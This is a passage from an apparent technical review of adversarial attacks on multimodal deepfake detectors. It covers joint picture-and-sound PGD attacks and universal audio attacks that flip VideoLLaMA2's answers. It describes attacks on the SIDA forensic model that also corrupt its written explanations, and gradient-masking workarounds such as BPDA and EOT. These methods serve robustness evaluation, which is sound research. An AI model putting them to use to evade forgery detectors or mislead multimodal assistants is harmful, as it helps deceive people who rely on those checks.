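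Independence is also a strong assumption. Under attack, the combined detector catches only 30% of fakes if the picture branch catches every fake that the sound branch catches, and 50% if the two branches catch entirely different fakes.

Combining weak branches adds little robustness. If PGD succeeds on 99.6% of fakes against each of two independent branches, about its success rate on the face detectors that Serrano and colleagues tested, at least one branch would still detect the fake in only 0.8% of cases.

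An attacker can defeat a picture branch and a sound branch separately, but a pixel branch and a frequency branch read the same image, so one change has to fool both. The change that works best on one may be useless on the other. Under the "either flag" rule, a fake stays flagged if either branch resists every permitted change. It may also stay flagged when each branch can be fooled separately, because there may be no single change that fools both. Derived views could therefore make evasion harder than the table suggests. They don't make framing harder in this way, since the attacker needs to trip only one branch.

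Some late fusion works differently from the "either flag" rule. DFD-Lab compares only the highest "real" and "fake" scores, so an attacker could presumably fool it without changing a very suspicious picture, by raising the sound branch's "real" score at a single moment above the highest "fake" score.

### Why cross-attention gives no such guarantee

The late-fusion calculation works because changing the sound leaves the picture branch's answer untouched. Cross-attention removes that separation on purpose. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) describes an audio-visual detector that updates the features of each input with information from the other. If zᵥ holds the picture features and zₐ the sound features, the detector computes

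z̃ᵥ = LayerNorm(zᵥ + MHA(zᵥ, zₐ, zₐ))

z̃ₐ = LayerNorm(zₐ + MHA(zₐ, zᵥ, zᵥ)).

MHA (multi-head attention) runs several copies of the attention formula in parallel, and LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard size. The purpose is to find traces that a generator leaves in both tracks at once.

The sound features zₐ appear in both lines, so if an attacker alters only the audio, the updated picture features change too, even though every pixel is the same. There is then no separate picture branch that would still flag 30% of the fakes, and so no figure to put into the formula. Rescaling can make this worse, because if the altered sound produces a very large attention term, LayerNorm shrinks everything, including the part from the untouched picture.

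Cross-attention isn't always weaker, however. A detector that checks lips against speech may force the attacker to keep the two consistent, which limits the changes that are useful to the attacker. But researchers have to measure its robustness with a joint attack on the whole detector, because they can't calculate it from tests of the parts.

### Event recognition: the first systematic tests

Tian and Xu ran the first systematic tests of audio-visual models under joint attack. Their models recognise events, such as someone playing a cello or chopping wood, from six seconds of sound and one video frame. Separate networks extract features from each input, and the model joins the features end to end and passes them to a single classification layer. The PGD attacks took 10 steps. The table gives accuracy on two datasets, one of solo music performances and one of varied human activities:

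| Model and attack | Music clips | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound, no attack | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Picture and sound, PGD on sound only | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Picture and sound, PGD on picture only | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Picture and sound, PGD on both | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Picture-only model, no attack | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Sound-only model, no attack | 59.6% | 36.0% |

The joint attack did the most damage on both datasets, as expected. On the music clips, the picture-only model was 81.7% accurate, but the combined model got only 13.5% right under the sound-only attack. The picture was intact in both cases, so adding sound had let the attacker override good visual evidence.

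It is fairer to compare models when the attacker may change everything each model receives. Tian and Xu did this with FGSM and with MIM, an iterative attack with momentum, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Picture and sound, FGSM | Picture only, FGSM | Picture and sound, MIM | Picture only, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music clips | 15.4% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 8.1% | 18.7% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
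| AVE | 8.7% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 5.2% |

The combined model does better only on the music clips under FGSM. It classifies 16 of the 104 clips correctly, against 12, and this lead disappears under the stronger attack. Oddly, the picture-only model scores the same under both attacks on that dataset. Adding sound lowered the worst-case accuracy of these undefended models.

Tian and Xu also compared five fusion methods on the music clips, attacking both inputs with FGSM. Accuracy under attack was 15.4% when the features were joined end to end, 13.5% for a gated version in which each input scales the other's features, and 3.9% when the features were added together. They concluded that more interaction between picture and sound may weaken a model.

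That explanation doesn't fit the two simplest methods. When a single linear layer follows, joining the features and adding them both give a sum of one contribution from the picture and one from the sound, with no interaction. Joining gives the picture and sound features separate weights in that layer, while adding makes them share weights. The gated version does have interaction, and it held up nearly as well as plain joining. Whatever the reason for the advantage, it did not protect the model with joined features from PGD, which brought it down to 0% on the same dataset.

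### Matching faces to voices

Chen and colleagues attacked TalkNet, which is closer to a deepfake detector because it has to determine whether a face and a voice belong together, which it does using cross-attention. They ran PGD with random restarts on 450 clips that TalkNet had classified correctly. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is 100% when the model ranks every speaking face above every silent one.

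Attacking the sound alone lowered mAP from 100% to 99%, attacking the picture alone lowered it to 77%, and attacking both lowered it to 65.2%. Adding the sound attack to the picture attack therefore lowered mAP by about 12 more points, though it had little effect alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that sound is harder to attack because a clip has far fewer audio samples than pixels. The tiny audio budget is another possible reason, and their experiment can't separate the two.

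In one of their comparisons, attacks on TalkNet did more damage when they raised its combined training loss than when they raised the loss of its main output, the only one used for the final decision. The combined loss also covers two outputs that are discarded after training, one based mainly on the sound features and one on the picture features. A perfect search on the main output's loss should do about as well as any other method, so PGD was probably getting stuck there. An evaluator who tried only that loss would have overestimated TalkNet's robustness.

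Chen and colleagues computed the changes on two other versions of TalkNet, one without cross-attention and one with different audio features. Neither set of changes did much harm to the original.

### Attacks designed for video with sound

Attacks that exploit how picture and sound fit together transferred more easily between models. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* tested eight event-recognition models, built from different picture networks, sound networks and fusion methods. Changes computed with FGSM on one model fooled that model 78.3% of the time and the other seven 31.7% of the time on average.

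They then added two terms to the loss. One favours changes that affect the features in the same way throughout the clip, because features that persist over time matter to many models. The other lowers the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the picture features and the sound features. With both terms, the success rate averaged 95.2% across all eight models. When the attackers prepared the changes using any seven of the models together, they fooled the eighth every time.

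The attack also worked on a much larger model. Of 100 clips that the researchers prepared using conventional models, 74 misled VideoLLaMA2, which answers written questions about a video and its sound. The best earlier attack misled it with 41.

In these tests, the iterative version of FGSM sometimes did worse than a single step, even against the model whose gradients it used. A good search would do at least as much damage as one step with the same budget, so this is another sign of a search getting stuck. Against other models, a second explanation, which the researchers also give, is that a long search fits its changes too closely to the model it was run on.

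In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker can do by changing only the sound. They attacked models that take a video, its sound and a written question. They trained one ten-second sound, starting from a recording of ringing bells, and added it to every clip instead of computing a new change for each.

Before the attack, VideoLLaMA2 answered 95.6% of questions correctly on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos. The attack did not alter the video or the question. Its strongest version reversed 96% of the correct answers, reducing accuracy to 3.9%. The model's average confidence was 0.85 in the answers that the attack changed, compared with 0.93 without the attack, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

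This is partly because attention-based fusion lets an altered input increase its own influence. One version of the attack aimed only to make the model attend more to the sound. It raised the average attention score for the sound from 9.0 to 21.5 and reversed 56% of the correct answers.

Listeners would hear the added sound, however. Hussain and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 to 1.0 on a wave that runs from −1 to 1. In the strongest version, the added sound carried about four times the energy of the original. A version that attacked only the audio encoder still reversed 89% of the answers, with about 1.5 times the original's energy. The same sound reversed only 13.8% of correct answers about music videos.

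Their results also show how much an attack's apparent success rate depends on the number of steps and clips used. One run, which directly lowered the probability of the correct answer, reversed 10.3% of the answers after 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips. Another run with the same aim reversed 93.2% after 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips.

### Images with motion or text

Two works from 2026 deal with forgery detectors directly, though neither involves sound. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) compares several kinds of video detector under FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. Some detectors combine each frame's appearance with optical flow. Flow features were more stable than pixels when the attack did not target them. But the detectors compute flow from the altered frames, so changing the pixels was enough to break the motion branch too, and PGD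 did severe damage.

This is what one would expect from a derived view, and the possible conflict between branches did not protect these detectors. The work is a conference abstract based on a master's thesis and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of the video, were the most stable detectors in the comparison, rather than the detectors with a motion branch.

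*JECA²* (Qian, 2026) attacks SIDA, a vision-language model that takes an image and a written instruction and returns a verdict, a map of the altered region and a written explanation. The attack alternates between a PGD step that changes the image with the instruction fixed and a gradient step that changes the numerical form of the instruction with the image fixed. Changes to the image are limited to 8 gray levels. Changes to the instruction have no hard limit, but the attack penalizes moving away from the representations of real words.

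Qian started from 3,000 partly altered images and counted only those that SIDA had correctly flagged. All attacks on the image had the same budget:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM on the image | 66.2% |
| PGD on the image | 72.8% |
| PGD on the image, with terms that draw attention away from the altered region | 80.3% |
| Instruction only | 73.5% |
| Image and instruction | 87.2% |

The joint attack again beat both single-input attacks. But someone who uploads an image can't normally change the numbers that represent the instruction inside the system, so the relevant figure for them is 80.3%, or 78.6% when the attack has to estimate where the altered region is. Both are higher than for plain PGD, which means plain PGD missed successful changes within the same budget.

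A detector's explanation might alert a reviewer to a plain PGD attack, because a verdict of "real" could appear next to a description of suspicious edges. But an attacker who knows about this check can target the explanation as well. Qian had GPT-4 rate how well each explanation supported the wrong verdict. Only 14.6% of explanations scored 4 or more out of 5 after successful plain PGD attacks, compared with 87.6% after the joint attack.

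The attack depends on access to the model. Images that Qian crafted against SIDA fooled another forensic model, FakeShield, 38.5% of the time, and three older commercial models between 11.9% and 18.2% of the time. Random noise of the same size fooled the commercial models 2.7% of the time.

### The case for and against extra modalities

The argument for using more modalities is that a forger has to get more things right. *CapsFake* (2025) describes an image detector that combines several kinds of feature. The detector flagged 100% of fakes after a white-box FGSM attack and 96.8% after PGD, far more than its competitors, and the paper credits the multimodal design. Khan and colleagues also present CAMME, the detector that combines pixels, caption and frequencies, as robust to attack.

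The CapsFake figures cover only fakes, so a detector that flags nearly everything would score just as well. PGD may also have missed input changes that would fool the detector.

Nie and colleagues also found that audio-visual detectors were better than picture-only ones at detecting deepfakes from unfamiliar datasets. Their own detector still performed well when they degraded the picture or the sound. However, these tests didn't measure resistance to attacks.

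The benefit of adding modalities is uneven. *MVAD* (2025), a benchmark of generated video with sound, trained multimodal detectors on clips whose audio and video were both fake, then tested them on clips with one genuine track. The best average F1 score was 68.7%. One detector, AVFF, did well under noise and compression when only one particular track was fake, but random noise cut its F1 score to 2.35% when both were fake.

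The evidence against extra modalities making a detector harder to fool is stronger, and it comes from tests with actual attacks. The combined models in Tian and Xu's tests did worse than picture-only models in most comparisons under full attack. VideoLLaMA2 failed when only its sound changed, and the motion branches in the 2026 benchmark failed along with the pixels. However, none of these models had defences, and most of them recognise events or answer questions rather than detect deepfakes. The results show that extra modalities don't bring robustness by themselves, but a second input might still help a detector whose branches are each hard to fool.

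An extra input can clearly help when the attacker has no control over it. For example, a platform might compare an uploaded video with its own recording of the same speech. The audio in the uploaded file doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can alter it too.

### The missing test on audio-visual deepfake detectors

Almost no one has published results for joint PGD against detectors that judge deepfakes from both picture and sound. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of Deepfake Detectors to Multimodal Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a student project with advisers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that existing research mostly attacks one modality at a time. It aims to compare joint attacks with single-input ones, but its abstract gives no results.

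Work on related problems shows that the method is feasible. *SyncBreaker* (2026) alters several inputs to generators that make a portrait speak, so that the lips no longer match the sound. This is meant to stop others from animating someone's likeness, and the tests assume full knowledge of the generator. Detectors built to withstand attacks are rare even for silent video. Cakiroglu and colleagues identify two recent ones with public code, neither designed for video or framing.

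A direct test would compare a picture-only detector, a sound-only detector and a combined one, with thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate. The evaluator would attack every input each detector receives, using the same budgets throughout, and try both framing and evasion. Framing is especially worth testing on lip-speech detectors, since creating a mismatch between lips and speech may be easier than hiding one.

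## What is gradient masking, and where does it arise in a detector?

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are missing, useless or misleading even though some changes within the attack budget would fool it. PGD then misses those changes, so the detector looks more robust than it is. In a deepfake detector, the cause is often an ordinary component rather than a deliberate defence, such as a face crop, a caption or a very confident output. An evaluator who knows which component breaks the gradient can usually work around it.

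### The term and its three types

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the same example closest, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change may still alter the label.

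Later definitions are broader. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, even if the defender masked them unknowingly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) focuses on whether the local gradient usefully aligns with the direction of the nearest adversarial example, an altered input that the model gets wrong. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. This view suits multimodal detectors, because a broken gradient in one of three branches may weaken PGD without stopping it.

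Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found masking in seven of nine recent defences and distinguished three types:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are incorrect, because an operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the model makes each time it runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to guide a search.

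The types overlap in practice. A saturated output, for example, has a tiny gradient that rounding then turns into zero.

### Shattered gradients: crops, codecs and captions

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the operations between the input and the loss. If one operation has a derivative of zero, no gradient reaches anything before it, however sensitive the rest of the network is.

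Rounding is the simplest case of gradient masking. Goodfellow describes it as a staircase. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the staircase is almost a straight line, so a classifier that receives the rounded input works much as before. But each step is flat, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. Image and video codecs also round. JPEG, for example, converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients, rounds the coefficients and converts them back into pixels.

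Face tracking can also break the gradient in a deepfake detector. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on detectors that track the face in each frame, crop it, resize it and pass it to a classifier. If the tracker reports its box in whole pixels, a small change to the frame either leaves the box where it was or makes it jump.

Captions behave in the same way because they are made of discrete words. Suppose a captioning model gives "man" a probability of 0.60 and "woman" 0.40, and outputs the more likely word. If a small change to the pixels lowers the probability of "man" to 0.59, the caption stays the same, so the detector's caption branch receives the same input. The gradient through this branch with respect to the pixels is therefore zero, even if changing "man" to "woman" would reverse the detector's verdict.

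The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Let g be the operation that breaks the gradient and f the rest of the detector:

1. Forwards, run the real g on the file x, then run f on g(x) to get the real score and loss.
2. Backwards, carry the gradient through f as usual. At g, use the derivative of a smooth substitute.

If g barely changes its input, as with rounding or light compression, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The approximation is then

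∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

If rounding changes a pixel from 100.4 to 100, the evaluator computes the network's gradient at 100 and uses it to adjust the unrounded value, 100.4. After enough steps, that value rounds to a different integer. Athalye and colleagues used this substitute gradient to get past JPEG compression.

BPDA has to use the real operation in the forward pass and the differentiable substitute only in the backward pass. When the substitute was used in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Even with the real forward pass, the gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

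A poor substitute can leave much of the masking in place. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its designers tested it with BPDA, approximating both operations with the identity. But dropping pixels is differentiable, so a stronger attack might use the true derivative for that step and approximate only the reconstruction.

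The same principle applies to a face crop. Once the box is fixed, cropping and resizing with ordinary interpolation are both differentiable. Only the box's position needs an approximation, and the evaluator can treat it as constant during each backward pass. Hussain and colleagues' 2020 attack altered the cropped face and put it back in the frame. When they saved the video uncompressed, the attack succeeded on 99.05% of frames on average. An evaluator should still rerun the tracker on the finished file, because the altered face could shift the box.

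The identity function can't stand in for a captioning step in the backward pass, because captioning turns pixels into words. An attacker could instead use an average of the candidate words' numerical vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "man" has a probability of 0.60 and "woman" 0.40, the forward pass uses the vector for "man", while the backward pass uses the derivative of 0.60 times the vector for "man" plus 0.40 times the vector for "woman". The attacker can then use the gradient to find which pixel changes would make "woman" more likely. Hong and colleagues' video detector computes optical flow with a conventional algorithm, and a neural network that estimates flow could supply the backward pass for that step.

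### Stochastic gradients: random frames and crops

Some detectors randomly sample frames from a video or crops from an image. The gradient can differ from one sample to the next, and parts of the file that the detector didn't sample get no gradient.

Suppose a detector draws 16 frames at random from a 300-frame clip every time it runs, and PGD takes 40 steps. Each frame has about a 5% chance of being drawn at each step, so PGD updates it only about twice. With a step size of a tenth of the budget, PGD moves the frame's pixels by only about a fifth of the budget from their starting point.

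Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient for one draw with an average over many. If t is a random choice of frames, crop or other transformation from the distribution T, the attacker maximises the expected loss, using

∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₙ(x))) / n,

where E is the average over T and t₁ to tₙ are n fresh draws at each PGD step. The attacker averages first and takes the sign afterwards. If three crops give a pixel gradients of 5, −1 and −1, their average is 1, so the pixel should go up, although two of the three crops alone would have sent it down.

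Athalye and colleagues used EOT on a defence that resizes each image at random and pads it with a random border. The defence's designers had tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed patterns, which lowered accuracy to 32.8%, and had said that searching over many more patterns was computationally impossible. EOT lowered accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel value by at most 8 gray levels. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

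The number of draws needed depends on the detector. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten and found no significant gain from more. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number at 10 to 30 and warns that the average must be accurate before anyone declares an attack successful. These figures come from image classifiers. In the 300-frame example, ten draws reach only about 42% of the frames at each step, and 30 draws reach about 81%. Later steps reach the remaining frames, so a video attack needs many steps as well as many draws.

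*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) shows the effect of stopping an attack early. It combines BPDA with EOT when a defence is both random and non-differentiable. Defences without randomness quickly gave the attack's target answer a probability near 1. After 20 steps, that probability was only 0.6 for the weakest randomized defence and under 0.05 for the strongest, and both figures kept rising with more steps.

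EOT also helps with changes made after the attacker uploads a file. In 2020, Hussain and colleagues found that their attack at first failed after video compression. When they averaged the loss over random blur, noise, shifts and resizing, the altered videos still fooled the detectors after compression.

### Vanishing gradients: saturated outputs

A detector can be so confident that a computer rounds its gradient to zero. Take a detector with one logit, z, which the logistic function turns into a score:

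score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The label is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real file. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is the score minus the label. For a fake with a logit of 20, the exact score is about 0.999999998, so the derivative should be about −0.000000002. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a derivative this small would be enough.

But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store that score. The largest number it can represent below 1 is about 0.99999994, and the score is much closer to 1. The computer therefore stores exactly 1, and the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0. Every pixel's gradient is this derivative times the pixel's effect on the logit, so it is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD's steps don't change the image. A random start rarely helps, because the logit at the new point is probably still high enough for the score to round to 1.

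Measured robust accuracy on such files is 100%, whatever the detector's true robustness on them. For example, if 600 of 1,000 correctly flagged fakes have logits of 20 or more, robust accuracy measured with PGD may still be 60%, even if a change within the budget could reverse the verdict on all 1,000.

The rounding begins at a logit of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, and at about 8 in the 16-bit arithmetic that many programs use to save time. It affects attacks on real files and attacks on fakes differently. A real file with a logit of −20 has a score of about 0.000000002, which 32-bit arithmetic can store because it represents numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. The gradient therefore keeps its correct sign, and PGD can search for changes that make the detector call the file fake, even though it makes no progress on a fake with a logit of 20. An evaluation that attacks only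 fakes would test only the masked case.

The logit itself still has a usable gradient, since nothing has rounded it away. The remedy is to attack the logit directly: lower z for a fake, or raise it for a real file. For a detector with one logit per class, the attacker lowers the difference between the "fake" and "real" logits. Hussain and colleagues' 2020 attack did this with the loss

max(z_fake − z_real, 0),

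which it minimised. The search stops when the two logits are equal, at a score of 0.5. If the detector's threshold is lower than that, the file is still flagged. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the difference has to fall below about −1.4, so the evaluator should lower the floor in the formula to match.

In exact arithmetic, changing the loss would make no difference to PGD on a single file with a two-class detector. The cross-entropy gradient for a fake is the gradient of z_real − z_fake multiplied by the score for "real". That multiplier is always positive, so the signs are the same. If the two losses give clearly different results in such a test, the likely cause is rounding. (Averaging with EOT is an exception, because cross-entropy gives very little weight to the frames or crops on which the detector is most confident.)

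*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this kind of masking in classifiers that had no defence at all. They decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the accuracy left on one network, ResNet-20, trained once on clearly filled or empty bubbles and once with ambiguous marks added:

| Budget in gray levels | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit loss | Ambiguous marks added, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks added, logit loss |
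|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

A budget of 255 lets the attacker replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so 100% accuracy is impossible at that budget. The two losses gave identical accuracy at every budget on CaiT, a vision transformer also trained on the clear marks, as the formula predicts for a model whose outputs have not saturated.

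These networks have two outputs, and the computer stores the small score for the wrong class separately, so the gradient stays nonzero at higher confidence than it would with one logit. A difference of about 37 between the logits still gave a nonzero gradient, while a difference of about 98 gave exactly zero. Masking also affected one class more than the other. On a smaller network trained on the clear marks, the gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 500 filled bubbles tested and for none of the 500 empty ones.

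Auto-PGD usually comes with a different logit loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A deepfake detector has no third logit, so that formula doesn't work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* dropped the division and kept only the difference.

Another remedy for a masked gradient is rescaling. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a network whose units were almost always fully on or fully off. The gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left those images unchanged and the network kept 96.6% accuracy. They then computed the gradient with less steep units, used it to alter the images, and tested the original network on them. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

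*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides each input's logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the loss never saturates.

Rescaling doesn't always work, though. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) studied defensive distillation, a training method that made their network's logits roughly 80 times larger. Scaling the logits back down did not make FGSM work, and they couldn't explain why. Their own attack, which uses a loss on the logits, succeeded every time.

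Gradients can also vanish over a long computation. A detector that first cleans its input with a diffusion model, as in Kayhan and Yan's work on speech, may run a network many times in a loop before classifying the result. For such loops, Athalye and colleagues suggest reparameterization. The attacker searches over a variable u and sets the input x = h(u), where h is differentiable and produces only files that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. The gradient then passes through h and skips the loop.

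### Exploding gradients: logarithms of frequency coefficients

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, includes detectors that look for traces in the frequency spectrum among its main families. The coefficients of a cosine transform shrink rapidly towards the high frequencies, and *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) takes their logarithm before plotting them. Feeding these logarithms to a detector's classifier makes faint traces easier to use, but also makes the detector's gradient very uneven.

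The derivative of log c is 1/c, which is 1,000 for a coefficient of 0.001 and 0.1 for a coefficient of 10. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both logarithms, the smaller coefficient has 10,000 times as much influence on the pixel gradient.

That influence is misleading because the slope of 1,000 holds only while the coefficient stays close to 0.001. The pixel weights in CAMME's transform, as Khan and colleagues define it, lie between −1 and 1. Changing a single pixel by one gray level, or 0.0039 on the 0 to 1 scale, can therefore shift a coefficient by up to 0.0039, almost four times the original 0.001. PGD changes every pixel at once, so the slopes it follows in its first step no longer apply after that step.

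BPDA can help here too, since Athalye and colleagues note that it can give a more useful gradient even for an operation that is already differentiable. The evaluator keeps the real logarithm in the forward pass and, for positive coefficients, uses 1/(c + 0.1) as the slope in the backward pass. The two slopes become about 9.9 and 0.099, so their ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. The constant 0.1 needs tuning, because too large a value would hide real weaknesses in the high frequencies.

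Logarithmic spectrograms pose the same problem in quiet passages, where the energy is close to zero. Liu, Wu and colleagues avoided it in their 2019 attack on speech detectors by changing the logarithmic spectrogram directly, but an attacker who has to keep changes to the sound wave within a set limit can't do that.

### When one branch hides the weakness of another

Even if every branch has a correct gradient, the sum of these gradients can point in the wrong direction. This matters most for derived views, where PGD uses only the summed gradient for each pixel.

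Imagine a detector that adds a logit from a pixel branch to one from a frequency branch, and flags an image if the sum is positive. The attacker controls one number, x, between −1 and 1:

- the pixel branch gives 1 + 3x;
- the frequency branch gives 1 − 5x, but never less than 0.5 or more than 1.5.

At x = 0 the sum is 2. The pixel branch has a slope of 3 and the frequency branch has a slope of −5, for a total of −2, so PGD increases x to lower the score. With a step size of 0.2, it reaches x = 0.2, where the sum is 2.1. The frequency branch has hit its lower limit there and its slope is 0, so the pixel branch's positive slope makes PGD step back to x = 0. PGD keeps alternating between these two points.

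The attack succeeds in the other direction. At x = −1, the frequency branch gives 1.5 and the pixel branch gives −2, so the sum is −0.5 and the image passes as real. An attack on the pixel branch alone would have moved straight to this point. The steep but limited frequency branch had masked the pixel branch's weakness.

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) identified this effect between the terms of a loss. When attacking an image classifier with several classes, one term serves to raise the logit of a wrong class and the other to lower the logit of the right one. If the terms require opposite changes to a pixel, the term with the larger gradient determines the change, even when following the other would work better. To measure the imbalance, they consider only the pixels where the terms conflict. They add up the size of the net gradient separately for the pixels where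 each term has the larger gradient, then divide the larger total by the smaller.

Their margin decomposition attack deals with this by spending the first 20 of its 100 steps on one term alone, alternating between the two terms at each restart, and the remaining 80 on the full loss. Of 17 defended classifiers of small photographs, six were more than two percentage points less accurate under this attack than under the best other single attack that didn't try each wrong class in turn. The difference from plain PGD was sometimes much greater. With the same budget of 8 gray levels, one defence kept 73.1% accuracy under PGD with five restarts and 45.1% under margin decomposition.

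Label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a target of 100% confidence with a lower one, was one cause of gradient masking. An otherwise undefended network had 0% accuracy under PGD without label smoothing and appeared to have 10.9% with it. The margin decomposition attack reduced the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 0%.

Splitting the loss in this way may help little on a deepfake detector, because it has only two classes. In the ballot classifier, the two logits for one image were 49.2 and −48.6, nearly equal and opposite, so lowering one would probably raise the other anyway. The natural way to split a multimodal detector's loss is by branch. An evaluator could attack the pixel branch in the first steps of one restart and the frequency branch in the first steps of the next, then attack the final score in the remaining steps. If cross-attention leaves no separate branch scores,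 the evaluator can run the full forward pass and block the gradient from one branch during the backward pass.

A random start below −0.1 would also have solved the one-number example. But in a real image, one branch may dominate thousands of pixels at once, and Ma and colleagues report that random restarts don't easily overcome the imbalance.

Fusion by maximum, as in DFD-Lab, is an extreme case because the gradient reaches only the moments in the clip with the largest "real" and "fake" scores. Another moment may be far easier to alter, but PGD gets no gradient from it until one of its scores becomes the largest.

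Ma and colleagues tested loss terms rather than detector branches, so their results don't show how often branches mask each other. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose attack on TalkNet worked better when the loss also covered outputs based mainly on one input.

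## Does hiding the gradient make a detector robust?

Hiding the gradient does not make a detector robust. Masking can keep PGD from finding the changes that fool a detector, but those changes still exist within the perturbation budget, and another attack may find them. Researchers have shown this for a series of defences since 2018, mostly in image classification and more recently in the detection of generated video.

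### The argument in four steps

1. A detector is robust on a file if no change within the budget reverses its verdict. This depends only on the verdicts it gives to the files that the budget allows.
2. An attack is one search among those files. PGD examines a few dozen or a few hundred of them, and the gradient determines which ones.
3. Masking changes the gradient. It can steer PGD towards harmless files, or stop it from moving at all, while every verdict stays the same.
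4. PGD can therefore fail whether or not a harmful change exists. If masking would have made it fail in either case, its failure is no evidence of robustness.

One line of code can hide a detector's gradient without changing any of its verdicts. Suppose a detector flags a file when its score reaches the threshold τ, and a new version replaces that score with 1 if it reaches τ and 0 otherwise. Both detectors give the same verdict on every file, so their robust accuracy is the same. But the new score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and PGD stays at its random starting point. If PGD fooled the old detector on every fake, it will fool the new one on hardly any, although the altered files from the first attack would still fool the new detector.

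The ballot classifiers from the previous section are a real example. Auto-PGD failed on them, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that plain PGD and the momentum attack MIM also suffered from masking on ResNet-20 with the cross-entropy loss. Even with an unlimited budget, MIM left one of the networks at 16% accuracy.

A developer could add the same line of code to Tau-Anchor, the detector that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The line would mask the detector's gradients completely but leave it just as robust as before. A masked gradient is therefore a reason to distrust a PGD result, but it doesn't prove that the detector is fragile.

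Most real cases probably involve both some masking and some robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* criticises existing tests for giving mostly yes-or-no results and proposes several low-compute measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. All nine were for image classifiers, and seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

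The table compares the designers' own results with those of the new attacks, all with a budget of about 8 gray levels:

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so there is no useful gradient. The designers had built a special version of PGD for these rows, and it left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0%. With half the perturbation budget, the attack still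 reduced accuracy to 1%.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a similar but more probable one before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because the gradient vanishes over such a long computation and the attack needs a lot of computing power. BPDA avoids that long computation on the backward pass.

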